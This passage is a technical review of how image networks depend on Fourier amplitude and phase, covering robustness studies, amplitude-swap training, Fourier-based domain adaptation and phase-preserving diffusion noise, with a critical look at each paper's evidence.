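Lowering the contrast, which multiplies nearly all the amplitudes by the same number, reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 14 percentage points. Adding random noise to the training pictures, a common way to make networks more robust, helped with blur but made the loss from low contrast much worse. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of transformations to the training pictures, almost eliminated that loss, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations. How much a network depends on amplitude therefore varies a lot with its training.

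Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off by frequency. Fine gratings are weak in photographs, so added noise obscures them first, and a network trained with noise learns to rely on coarse ones. Fog and low contrast mostly change those coarse gratings. To test this, they added one grating at a time to the test pictures and counted the errors. The ordinary network tolerated only the coarsest gratings. The network trained with noise made far fewer errors with fine ones and slightly more with the coarsest. An added grating alters both the amplitude and the phase at its frequency, so the experiment shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to but can't separate the effects of amplitude and phase.

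They also trained a network on artificial noise with the same typical strength at each frequency as the change that fog makes to a picture. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent, which suggests that matching the amplitudes was not enough to prepare the network for fog.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three convolutional networks. One experiment gave every picture the average amplitude spectrum of the whole set. Another shifted the phases by random amounts of up to 180 degrees in either direction. Six observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose one of 16 categories.

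People did slightly better than the networks in both experiments. The gap was larger for blur, rotation and added noise. As phase noise increased, one network, ResNet-152, answered "dog" or "bird" more and more often, whereas people kept spreading their answers over all the categories. Equalising amplitudes had a small effect, but swapping them could have a larger one, because a swap usually changes a picture more than an average spectrum does.

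Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks trained on one kind of image distortion, including phase noise, did far better than people on that kind, but this mostly did not carry over to other kinds. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that the best models had overtaken people on most of 17 sets of unusual images, though they still made different mistakes from people. The human data came from 85,120 trials with 90 people.

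### Amplitude-Phase Recombination: the swap tests

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, applied Oppenheim and Lim's swap to networks by combining the phases of a picture of a revolver with the amplitudes of a picture of a jigsaw puzzle. The result still looks like a revolver, but a convolutional network labelled it a jigsaw puzzle. When they exchanged amplitudes within each of two pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, the network gave each hybrid the label of the picture that had supplied its amplitudes. The same happened with pictures from outside the training categories, which the network had confidently mislabelled.

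Chen and colleagues give striking examples but don't report how often a label follows the amplitudes. Their formal statements are equally limited. One is that there exists a pair of pictures for which a network without special training will label the hybrid by its amplitudes, and a single example is enough to prove that. The jigsaw may also be a favourable choice, because its joints repeat at fairly regular intervals and a hybrid tends to keep some of the texture of a picture with a regular pattern.

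In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Alper Yıldırım formed 2,488 pairs of pictures from 100 ImageNet categories and tested two networks that process images partly in the Fourier domain. Both networks labeled about 78 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. When Yıldırım combined the phases of one picture's raw pixels with the amplitudes of the other's, the networks gave the label of the picture that supplied the phases only about 14 percent of the time. This is well above the 1 percent expected from guessing, but far below what one would expect of people. The other 86 percent of labels didn't necessarily match the amplitudes, because a network can also choose one of the other 98 categories.

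Chen and colleagues gave a second argument for their claim that networks rely more on amplitude than on phase. They trained networks on images rebuilt from parts of the amplitude and phase spectra, such as all the phases with only the coarse amplitudes. Accuracy varied more when they removed amplitudes than when they removed phases.

The comparison is uneven, though. The experiment replaced each missing amplitude with 1, which is far below the normal value for a coarse grating, so the grating almost vanished and its phase became useless. A grating with a missing phase stayed at full strength but in the wrong position. Each network also trained on its own altered pictures, so the experiment measures what a network can learn from those pictures, not what an ordinary network relies on.

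### Amplitude-Phase Recombination: the training method

Chen and colleagues used the swap to teach networks to ignore amplitude. The version for pairs of pictures, APR-P, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and make a shuffled copy of it, so that each picture has a random partner.
2. Compute the Fourier transform of every picture.
3. Give each picture its partner's amplitudes and keep its own phases.
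4. Transform back, and train the network on the result with the label of the picture that supplied the phases.

Amplitude no longer predicts the label in these hybrids, so relying on it no longer helps. The single-picture version, APR-S, makes two copies of a picture, alters each with different random operations such as rotation, and combines the phases of one copy with the amplitudes of the other. Chen and colleagues also used both versions together.

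| Measure | Standard training | APR-P | APR-S | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | 5.4% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 29.0% | 19.7% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| Error on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures | 55.6% | 46.6% | 36.8% | 33.9% |
| Corrupted ImageNet, error relative to an older network | 80.6% | 69.3% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| Telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones | 88.1% | 93.1% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
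| Accuracy under adversarial attack | 43.2% | 44.1% | 45.0% | 45.7% |

The corrupted pictures contain 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, that the networks hadn't seen in training. The fifth row gives the probability, as a percentage, that the network is more confident about a picture from a category it knows than about one from a different collection. Guessing would score 50.

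APR-P is the best evidence that swapping amplitudes helps, because its only other augmentations were the flips and crops used in standard training. It cut errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures by about a third. Much of the larger gain from APR-S may come from its random operations, which Chen and colleagues took from an earlier method called AugMix. On the same pictures, AugMix had an error rate of 12.5 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for APR-S. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, AugMix did slightly better than APR-S.

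The gains varied with the kind of damage. On ImageNet, the two methods together reduced the relative error from 79 to 57 for low contrast and from 75 to 49 for fog. They made no difference for zoom blur, which smears a picture outwards from its centre. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from a network that had learned to ignore amplitude, because lowering contrast changes only amplitude, while zoom blur also disturbs where things are.

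Chen and colleagues argue that common kinds of damage change the amplitudes of fine gratings a lot and the phases very little, but random noise changes both. If the noise at some frequency is stronger than the grating there, the measured phase is close to random. The relative error for Gaussian noise still fell from 79 to 55, so the training must have taught the networks more than to ignore amplitude. It may have made them less sensitive to noise, because every amplitude swap adds faint noise to a picture.

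The swaps had little effect on resistance to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to the pixels to cause a wrong answer. All the networks in the last row of the table had also trained on attacked pictures, which accounts for most of their resistance. The swaps added at most 2.5 points.

### Animals and vehicles with scrambled phases

Scrambling the phases of a picture makes networks less accurate, which would hardly happen if they relied on amplitude instead of phase. In *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) had 14 people and four convolutional networks sort 576 pictures into animals and vehicles. In one condition they replaced each phase with a weighted average of the true phase and a random one. People got 80 percent of the pictures right when the random phase had a weight of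 58 percent. The networks fell to the same accuracy at weights between 34 and 43 percent.

So these networks needed accurate phases even more than people did. This doesn't contradict the swap examples, because a network can be sensitive to changes in both amplitude and phase. But it counts against the view that people recognise things by phase and networks by amplitude.

People and networks also tended to agree about the two most heavily scrambled sets more than their accuracies alone would predict. They may have been responding to the same remaining clues. Overall amplitude is an obvious candidate, but De Cesarei and colleagues didn't test this.

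The researchers found the biggest difference between people and networks when they removed coarse gratings. If the reported thresholds are base-two logarithms, people could manage without any gratings below about 65 cycles per picture, whereas the networks needed gratings down to between 11 and 14. The difference was smaller when the researchers removed fine gratings instead.

De Cesarei and colleagues suspected that the 1/f spectrum was responsible. Networks may learn to neglect fine gratings because these are weak in the pictures, whereas the human retina is thought to amplify them. They whitened all the pictures and retrained the networks. Three of the four could then classify pictures without gratings below about 36 to 38 cycles, while their tolerance of scrambled phases barely changed. Accuracy on pictures without fine gratings fell somewhat.

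The strength of a grating in the training pictures can affect whether the network learns to use its phase. This dependence on amplitude is subtler than using the spectrum as a clue to the category. It may also explain why Yin and colleagues got such good results from fine gratings alone, because their networks had trained only on those.

### The amplitude and phase of an outline

*Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* (Baker, Wilder and Elder, 2024) concerns the outlines of shapes rather than the brightness of pixels. An outline is a closed loop, and a computer can describe it as a sum of waves that run around the loop. The outline of a starfish, for example, has a strong wave with five cycles. The wave's amplitude reflects how far the arms stick out, and its phase affects where they point. Waves with few cycles give the overall shape, and waves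 with many cycles give details such as fur.

Baker and colleagues showed animal silhouettes to 68 people, who sorted them into nine categories, and to three neural networks. One network was the convolutional ResNet-50. The other two, ViT and SWIN, were vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. The researchers altered each outline above a certain frequency, either by removing the waves or by keeping their amplitudes and randomising their phases.

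People did slightly worse with random phases than with the waves removed, but all three networks did better. Removing the waves may have hurt the networks only because it left unnaturally smooth shapes, so the researchers also tried random phases with typical amplitudes that gave no clue to the animal. The networks again did better than with the waves removed, but ViT and SWIN did worse than with the animal's own amplitudes. These two transformers can therefore use information in an outline's amplitudes when its phases are random, and people apparently can't.

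The result provides little evidence about swapping the spectra of photographs. An outline's amplitudes describe how much it bends at each scale, and the silhouettes are uniform inside. Changing an outline's amplitudes changes both the amplitude and phase spectra of the picture containing it.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

In Yıldırım's study, the swaps for a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, took place inside the network. At a given layer, each picture produces a grid of positive and negative numbers. Yıldırım combined the sizes of one picture's numbers with the plus and minus signs of another's, then let the network finish. When the swap was made in the last layers, the transformer 91 percent of the time gave the label of the picture that had supplied the signs. Its accuracy on single pictures also stayed above 90 percent when every number kept its sign but had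 its size replaced with an average.

Yıldırım treats the sign as the counterpart of phase and concludes that networks store identity in a phase-like code. But part of the effect has the same cause as in the photograph swap, which is that exchanging signs is a much bigger change than exchanging sizes. The similarity between a hybrid and the picture that supplied its signs follows the formula that gave 0.785 for photographs, with the sizes of the numbers in place of the amplitudes. For unrelated numbers that follow a bell curve, the formula gives $2/\pi$, or 0.64, and Yıldırım measured values of 0.7 to 0.8. Yıldırım accepts that the unequal exchange inflates the similarity and relies on the labels instead, but the labels come from the same exchange.

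Despite this result, the transformer may still use the photograph's amplitudes. Its first layers compute those signs from the whole picture, so the signs can depend on amplitudes as well as phases. In the two networks for which Yıldırım reports both tests, the hidden swap changed the label about five times as often as the pixel swap did.

ResNet-50 is an exception because it sets negative numbers to zero after each block. The numbers it passes on have no signs to swap, and replacing their sizes with averages reduced its accuracy almost to chance. When Yıldırım swapped signs just before the zeroing step, up to 88 percent of labels followed the signs. So whether a network appears to use "phase" or "amplitude" internally can depend on where in the network the researcher tests it.

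Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or match them with text, are now the more important case, but they have not been tested directly. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that these models are fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because their huge training sets include such damage. It focuses on noise, blur and snow, which affect the models more. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) examines how a prompt's wording affects how well models such as Qwen3-VL handle degraded pictures. Catal and colleagues trained a single set of added modules for CLIP, first on phase and then on amplitude. None of these studies swaps the amplitudes of two photographs and records which photograph the model describes. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares the mistakes of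 people and networks, but it uses convolutional networks and the 2018 pictures of Geirhos and colleagues.

### Does the model claim hold?

The answers of ordinary convolutional networks depend on amplitude. Lowering an image's contrast doesn't change its phases, yet it reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. Whether the answers of current vision-language models also depend on amplitude hasn't been tested. These models may well tolerate changes in contrast and blur that caused errors in the networks of 2019, but they could still fail when amplitudes are swapped.

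The claim that a network's answer shouldn't depend on amplitude is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues tested it by training a network to predict two labels for each hybrid, one for the picture that supplied the phases and one for the picture that supplied the amplitudes. The network did better as they gave more weight to the phase label, especially on corrupted and unfamiliar pictures. With both versions of their method, errors on ordinary pictures fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and rose only from 23.9 to 24.4 percent on ImageNet.

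It therefore makes sense to reduce a network's dependence on amplitude when it has to name objects in pictures of uncertain quality. This doesn't justify removing amplitude from its input, and networks trained on phase-only images did worse when they had to generalise to photographs. With AutoAugment, a network can also become almost insensitive to contrast without amplitude swaps.

The advice is wrong for other tasks, such as training a network to reject blurred photographs. A Gaussian blur changes only the amplitudes. APR-P would give a blurred photograph the amplitudes of a sharp one but keep the label "blurred". This would train the network to ignore blur.

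## 2020 to 2026: exchanging amplitude to train models for new domains

A driving program trained to recognise roads and pedestrians in a video game may make far more mistakes on photographs of real streets. This is an example of domain shift, in which the task stays the same but the images a network is used on differ systematically from those it was trained on. Developers still train on game images because real photographs are expensive to label. For semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or sky, someone has to outline each object in a real photograph by hand, whereas a game engine can label every pixel automatically.

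If game pictures and photographs differed mainly in their amplitudes, a program could give the game pictures amplitudes from photographs and keep the original labels. This relies on a stricter version of the recognition claim, in which the street must stay recognisable and every pixel must also keep its class.

### Fourier Domain Adaptation

Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA*, turned this idea into a method called Fourier Domain Adaptation. It needs labelled pictures from the game and unlabelled photographs from real streets, and works as follows:

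1. Pick a game picture and a street photograph at random.
2. Compute the Fourier transform of each colour channel of both.
3. In a small window around zero frequency, replace the game picture's amplitudes with the photograph's. Keep all the game picture's other amplitudes and all its phases.
4. Transform back to an image.
5. Train the segmentation network on this image with the game picture's original labels.

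A parameter, $\beta$, sets the size of the window, which covers frequencies up to $\beta$ cycles per pixel in each direction. With $\beta=0.01$, the method replaces the amplitudes of gratings that repeat every 100 pixels or more. With $\beta=0.09$, that limit drops to about 11 pixels. Yang and Soatto kept $\beta$ at 0.15 or below because larger windows produced visible artefacts.

Even a small window holds much of a picture's contrast energy. In a picture of 1,024 by 512 pixels with a 1/f spectrum, the window at $\beta=0.01$ contains about 0.04 percent of the gratings and about a third of the contrast energy. At $\beta=0.09$ it contains about 3 percent of the gratings and 70 percent of the energy. The window also includes the zero-frequency term, so the game picture takes on the photograph's average red, green and blue.

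Yang and Soatto trained on 24,966 pictures from the game GTA5 and tested on 500 photographs of real street scenes from the Cityscapes collection. The usual score, mean intersection over union, is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotator assign to a class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, averaged over the classes. Used alone with $\beta=0.09$, the method scored 44.6 percent. CyCADA, which trains a separate network to make game pictures look real, scored 42.7 percent. Yang and Soatto give no score for a network trained on unaltered game pictures, but Hu and colleagues later got 37.0 percent for one with the same design and somewhat different training.

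Other techniques contributed a lot to the best published score, 50.5. Averaging the predictions of three networks with different windows, trained with an extra loss term, gave 46.8. The rest came from two rounds of self-training, in which networks treat confident predictions on real photographs as labels.

Window size hardly affected the score. Single networks trained with the extra loss term scored 44.6, 44.6 and 45.0 for $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the coarsest gratings, which carry overall colour and broad gradients of light. A simple colour correction might give much of the same benefit, but Yang and Soatto didn't test one.

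### A penalty for changing phase

In a companion paper, Yang and colleagues applied the same assumption to networks that translate images from one domain to another. Such a network learns to redraw game pictures so that a second network can't distinguish them from photographs. It can meet that goal and still turn sky into trees, which would make the labels wrong. A common safeguard, cycle consistency, requires that another network can recover the original picture from the translation, but Yang and colleagues show that sky and buildings can still become trees because the change is reversible.

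Their remedy is a loss that grows when the translator alters the phases. If $\varphi_j$ is the phase of the original picture at frequency $j$ and $\varphi'_j$ is the phase of the translated one, the loss is

$$L_{ph}=-\sum_j\cos(\varphi_j-\varphi'_j)$$

The penalty is lowest when every phase stays the same. An amplitude swap leaves every phase unchanged, but a translator trained with this penalty can still change some phases if that makes the picture look much more real. The penalty also weights every frequency equally, so the phase of a grating too weak to see matters as much as that of a strong one.

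With this loss, a segmentation network scored 45.3 on the same task. CyCADA scored 43.5 when Yang and colleagues retrained it, and a translator guided by an already trained segmentation network scored 44.4. These systems differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the phase term.

Yang and colleagues say the loss assumes that moving between domains changes the magnitude of the spectrum but not its phase. This assumption is too strong for cameras and games, because an out-of-focus lens reverses some phases and a game's trees have different shapes from real ones. The loss may still be useful, because an image translator that turns sky into trees has to change far more phases than one that adjusts the light.

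### Mixing amplitudes when the new domain is unknown

Fourier Domain Adaptation needs images from the new domain, which the developer doesn't have in domain generalisation. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* introduces FACT, a method that instead mixes amplitudes among the training images, while each image keeps its own label.

FACT also uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns from labelled pictures in the usual way. The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ follow the student's weights $\theta_s$ slowly:

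$$\theta_t\leftarrow 0.9995\,\theta_t+0.0005\,\theta_s$$

An additional loss compares the student's and teacher's predicted probabilities for all the categories. The student's predictions for each version of the picture, original or mixed, should match the teacher's predictions for the other version. For example, if the teacher assigns a picture of a horse a higher probability of being a giraffe than a house, the student should keep that ranking after the amplitudes change.

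The main test used PACS, a collection of 9,991 pictures in seven categories and four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Networks trained on three domains and were tested on the fourth. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on each unseen domain:

| Training | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6% | 76.8% | 95.9% | 69.5% | 79.9% |
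| Amplitude mixing only | 83.9% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 77.4% | 83.4% |
| Teacher loss only | 82.7% | 78.1% | 95.4% | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| Both (FACT) | 85.4% | 78.4% | 95.2% | 79.2% | 84.5% |

The full FACT method gained 4.6 points, and its teacher loss without amplitude mixing gained 2.8. In that version, the two views of a picture differed only by ordinary random cropping, flipping and colour changes, so part of FACT's gain does not depend on the Fourier transform.

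### Does the gain come from variety?

Amplitude mixing might help because amplitude contains only style, or because mixing makes the training pictures more varied. The next table helps to separate these explanations by comparing amplitude mixing with other changes. It gives average accuracies on PACS for ResNet-18. The last three rows come from a comparison by Hu and colleagues, and the others are results without the teacher loss from *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*.

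| Change during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.9% |
| Mix amplitudes with another picture's | 83.4% |
| Multiply each amplitude by a random number | 83.4% |
| Swap all amplitudes | 82.8% |
| Swap only coarse amplitudes | 82.3% |
| Vary the statistics of the network's internal features (DSU) | 84.1% |
| Blend two whole pictures and their labels (MixUP) | 78.5% |
| Paste part of one picture into another (CutMix) | 76.8% |

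Multiplying amplitudes by random noise did as well as mixing them, although it used no other picture or style. (If the strength given for this noise, 0.7, is a standard deviation, about 8 percent of the multipliers were negative and reversed the phase. At a strength of 0.3, which makes reversals very rare, accuracy was still 83.3 percent.) DSU did slightly better without any Fourier transform. So training doesn't require realistic amplitudes from another domain. But MixUP and CutMix, which also add variety, lowered accuracy. Variety in appearance seems to help when it leaves the objects' shapes in place, and amplitude mixing is one of several ways to provide it.

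The mathematical argument for FACT has the same limitation. For a linear classifier with weights $W$ applied to features $h$, the average loss over random changes $g$ to a picture $x$ is roughly the loss at the average features $\bar h$, plus

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^{T}H\Delta\right],\qquad \Delta=W^{T}\left(\bar h-h(g(x))\right)$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves. This term grows when the classifier gives weight to features that vary under the changes, so training reduces those weights. The argument then assumes that features derived from amplitude vary more than features derived from phase. It explains how a network learns to ignore amplitude, but not whether it should. Turning handwritten digits upside down at random while keeping their labels would, by the same logic, teach a network to ignore the difference between 6 and 9.

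### Networks trained on phase or amplitude alone

*A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* also includes a more direct test, with separate networks trained on original pictures, on phase-only pictures with every amplitude set to 20,000, and on amplitude-only pictures with every phase set to a constant. Each network started from scratch and learned from a single domain. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the originals.

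| Trained on | Version | Tested on photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Phase only | −4.7 | +3.2 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| Art | Phase only | −5.4 | +1.3 | +6.0 | +15.9 |
| Cartoons | Phase only | −11.5 | +0.3 | −4.1 | +18.6 |
| Sketches | Phase only | +10.7 | +14.6 | +21.3 | −1.1 |
| Photographs | Amplitude only | −14.0 | −4.2 | −4.4 | −0.1 |
| Art | Amplitude only | −18.4 | −22.0 | −5.6 | −10.7 |
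| Cartoons | Amplitude only | −14.0 | −7.5 | −15.9 | +1.4 |
| Sketches | Amplitude only | −4.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −14.0 |

Phase-only training improved accuracy in 10 of the 12 cases where the network was tested on a different domain from the one it was trained on. The two exceptions were training on art and testing on photographs, and training on cartoons and testing on photographs. When the training and test domains were the same, phase-only training reduced accuracy in three of the four cases, including a loss of 4.7 points for photographs. Discarding amplitude thus tends to remove information that differs between domains, but also information that is useful within a domain.

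The gains involving sketches are large because phase-only pictures resemble line drawings, so a network trained on them has already seen something close to a sketch. Training on the output of an edge detector might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

The amplitude-only networks almost certainly learned something about the categories, even though setting all phases to a constant makes the amplitudes hard to read. The paper nevertheless concludes from their results that amplitude "hardly contains any meaningful semantics". When the domain stayed the same, these networks scored 14 to 22 points lower than networks trained on the original pictures. If they had been guessing, the networks trained on original pictures would have been only 14 to 22 points better than guessing, which would be remarkably poor for seven categories in a familiar style. Most of what the amplitude-only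 networks learned may not have carried over to other domains.

### From assumption to premise

As motivation, Yang and Soatto observed that amplitude can vary considerably without affecting what people perceive. They limited the size of the window because of the artefacts. Later papers treat the idea as established. *Pulling Target to Source* (2023), which also trains segmentation networks for new domains, states that Fourier Domain Adaptation guarantees that every pixel keeps its label. It cites Yang and Soatto as having demonstrated the claim about perception, but they ran no tests with viewers and did not test whether pixels kept their labels.

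Hu and colleagues made the strongest assumption, stating as a formal premise that amplitude depends only on the domain. To support it, they compared the amplitude spectra of PACS pictures across domains. Cartoons and sketches stood out, while photographs and art largely overlapped. This shows that amplitude depends on the domain. To show that it depends on nothing else, they would also have to find that amplitude does not differ between categories within a domain, but the results from amplitude-only networks suggest that it does.

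Hu and colleagues' method, Phase Matching, combines amplitude mixing with a loss that compares patches. The loss trains the network to produce similar features for a patch in the original picture and the same patch in the mixed picture, and different features for patches from other places. In their ablation on PACS, amplitude mixing raised average accuracy from 79.9 to 83.4 percent. The full method reached 85.1 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for FACT. They describe their improvement on many benchmarks as slight.

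In moving from GTA5 to Cityscapes, Phase Matching scored 44.7 without training on any street photographs, about the same as Yang and Soatto's basic method, which took its amplitudes from such photographs. The two methods were trained differently, and Phase Matching had its extra loss, so the similar scores may be a coincidence. But they fit the evidence that varied amplitudes help about as much as amplitudes from the target domain.

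For a small vision transformer already trained on a very large set of pictures, FACT raised average accuracy on PACS only from 84.2 to 84.8 percent, and accuracy on sketches fell slightly. The large gains for ResNet-18 are therefore a poor guide to what amplitude mixing would do for newer networks. Phase Matching reached 86.5 percent with the transformer, so most of its gain there probably came from comparing patches.

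### Mixing phases as well

Xu and Tian (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization*, accept that phase carries meaning and amplitude carries style, but draw a different conclusion. If phase carries meaning, they argue, a network should also see mixtures of phases, so that it learns clearer boundaries between categories. Their rule depends on how two pictures are related:

| Domains | Categories | Mix amplitudes? | Mix phases? |
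|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No | Yes |
| Same | Different | No | Yes |
| Different | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Different | Different | Yes | No |

Mixing phases changes an image drastically. The method averages the angles as ordinary numbers, so phases of 170 and −170 degrees average to 0, although both angles are close to 180. For two unrelated photographs with equal weights, the result has an expected correlation of about $(2/\pi)^2$, or 0.41, with the photograph whose amplitudes it keeps. Adding phase noise of up to 120 degrees in either direction would lower the correlation about as much. Blending the pixels equally would give 0.71.

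Even so, the method did slightly better than FACT. With the larger ResNet-50, its average accuracy on PACS was 88.6 percent, against 87.9 percent for FACT. On a collection of everyday objects, it was 66.8 percent, against 66.6 percent. A network can evidently benefit from training that changes phase, so higher accuracy after amplitude mixing isn't evidence that phase must stay intact.

The results don't establish that the rule itself is right either. Xu and Tian tried eight variations, each changing one choice, and all scored between 87.8 and 88.3 percent. Accuracy on individual domains varied by up to 0.7 points between runs, so most of these differences could be chance.

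The method's description is also inconsistent about how to label mixed pictures. When the two source pictures differ in both domain and category, the mixed picture keeps the original label according to the text, but the equation mixes the two labels even though only the amplitudes change. If the program follows the equation, it treats amplitude as evidence of category, which contradicts the method's premise.

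### Choosing whose amplitudes to use

Recent work has paid more attention to which picture supplies the amplitudes. *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift* considers a harder problem, in which a network must sort unlabelled pictures that may come from unknown domains and belong to unknown categories. For example, a hospital's new machine may produce scans showing a disease that is missing from the hospital's labelled records.

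The paper first tests adding random swaps of coarse amplitudes to an existing sorting method. It reports that this may hinder learning in the unknown domain, and suggests that the swaps can distort a picture's structure or meaning. Its own method, FREE, therefore restricts swaps between domains once it has processed enough pictures, exchanging amplitudes only between pictures that the network confidently assigns to the same category.

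If amplitude depended only on the domain, the category of the other picture shouldn't matter. A benefit from matching categories would be evidence against this, but FREE also adds other techniques, so its overall advantage over random swaps doesn't show how much matching helps. Random swaps may also do harm simply by adding noise to unlabeled pictures, where the network has no labels to correct its mistakes.

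FREE also uses amplitude to decide which domain a picture comes from. It compares each unlabelled picture's amplitudes with those of the most similar labelled pictures, and treats low similarity as a sign of an unknown domain. This could misclassify a picture from a known domain if its category is new and has unusual amplitudes. For example, if the labelled photographs showed only coasts and forests, FREE might assign a photograph of a tower block from the same camera to an unknown domain.

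*DDS-UDA* (2026) outlines the optic disc and the cup inside it in pictures of the eye. It mixes each target picture's amplitudes with the average amplitudes of many source pictures, so noise or a fault in one source picture has less effect. An average spectrum also changes a picture less than another photograph's spectrum does. The paper still assumes that mixing amplitudes leaves the labels unchanged. For this task, that means the edge of the cup must stay in exactly the same place, which is a much stricter requirement than keeping the eye recognisable to a doctor.

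### When texture or brightness is the label

The PACS dataset is biased towards the idea that amplitude is only style, because its categories depend largely on shape. They include horses, houses and giraffes, and people can recognise each of them in a sketch that has hardly any of the original colour or texture. The handwritten and printed digits in another common test also depend largely on shape. Good results on these datasets don't show that amplitude mixing is safe when the label describes a material or a surface.

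The risk of wrong labels is clearest in land-cover classification. A satellite picture of a ploughed field may contain little except furrows, and exchanging the amplitudes of two regular textures can make each look like the other. If a program gave the field a forest's amplitudes but kept the label "field", it might train a network on a wrong label. The risk depends on the size of the window in which amplitudes are swapped. With $\beta=0.01$, furrows eight pixels apart would keep their amplitude, but a full swap would replace it.

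Catal and colleagues tested their modules for the vision-language model CLIP on such pictures. On EuroSAT, a set of 64-by-64-pixel satellite images showing ten kinds of land cover, the version that used only amplitude averaged 86.8 percent, against 76.1 for the best conventional method. With one labelled example per category, it scored 76.3 percent against 61.6. The modules also included a part that adjusts CLIP's features without a Fourier transform, so amplitude may not account for the whole improvement. Still, a method that discarded amplitude as style would have removed the input these modules use.

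Catal and colleagues' evidence that training on phase helps is weaker than it looks. Training on phase before amplitude raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, but it took 200 passes through the training images instead of 100. Reversing the order gave a gain of 1.8 points. When they used both spectra at once for 100 passes, the gain was only 0.5 points. Training the amplitude-only version for 200 passes would show how much of the gain comes from phase.

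The same problem may appear in Yang and Soatto's street scenes. Their full method had a higher average score than its closest competitor, BDL, in all four comparisons, covering two games or simulators and two network designs, but it scored lower on vegetation each time. The largest vegetation gap was for pictures from the SYNTHIA simulator, where it scored 61.7 against 79.2 for BDL, although it scored 24.0 against 11.6 on traffic signs. Vegetation has no fixed outline, so a network has to rely more on texture and colour. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the lower vegetation scores to the amplitude swap, but separate scores for each class are a sensible place to look for such damage.

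Brightness can be part of a label too. *Test-time Fourier Style Calibration for Domain Generalization* includes a test on white matter hyperintensities, which are areas of the brain that look unusually bright in certain scans. The scans came from 60 people at three sites with different scanners. When the network meets a new scan, the method moves the amplitudes of its internal features towards their average from training:

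$$\hat A=\tau\bar A+(1-\tau)A$$

The paper reports that its method outperforms earlier ones on this task as well. This is plausible even though brightness defines the label, because radiologists look for the difference in brightness between a lesion and the healthy tissue around it, and a scanner that brightens the whole picture brightens both. Setting $\tau$ to 1 would give every scan the same amplitudes and could remove part of that difference. The paper keeps $\tau$ adjustable because the amplitudes of the new pictures may contain information that helps to classify them.

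## 2022 to 2026: editing and generating images with phase held fixed

Programs that restyle or re-render pictures hold a picture's phases fixed, on the assumption that this keeps objects in place while colours and textures change. Amplitude exchange for training data relies on the same assumption. The newest programs also use a neural network to generate detail that was in neither source picture, so their output can differ from the original much more than an amplitude-swapped image does.

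### Why ordinary noise destroys the layout

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program mixes each picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, usually guided by a text prompt. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, give the ratio of signal to noise at frequency $f$ as $\bar\alpha_t C_f/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, where $C_f$ is the variance of the pictures' coefficients at that frequency. In pictures with a 1/f spectrum, this ratio is 10,000 times lower for a grating of 100 cycles than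 for a grating of one cycle. Noise therefore swamps the fine gratings first, and the phase of a swamped grating is close to random. By the last step the coarse gratings have gone too, and with them any record of where things were.

Generation reverses this, so the coarse layout appears before the detail. In his essay *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024), Sander Dieleman describes this as approximate autoregression in the frequency domain, meaning roughly that the model predicts fine gratings from coarse ones. But the order isn't essential, since Falck and colleagues did about as well on standard image tests with noise that swamps all frequencies at the same rate.

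### Noise that keeps the phases

Starting from random phases is fine when the only input is a text prompt, but it causes trouble when someone wants a video-game street to look like a photograph with every kerb in the same place. Zeng, Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralRemaster*, solve this by changing the noise and leaving the network's design alone. When Zeng and colleagues asked ChatGPT and the editing model Qwen-Edit to make a picture look real, the results no longer lined up with the original. Their own method works as follows:

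1. Take the Fourier transform of the input picture and keep its phases, $\varphi_I$.
2. Take the transform of ordinary random noise and keep its amplitudes, $A_\epsilon$.
3. Combine them into $A_\epsilon e^{i\varphi_I}$ and transform back.
4. Use the result in place of ordinary noise, both in training and as the starting point for generation.

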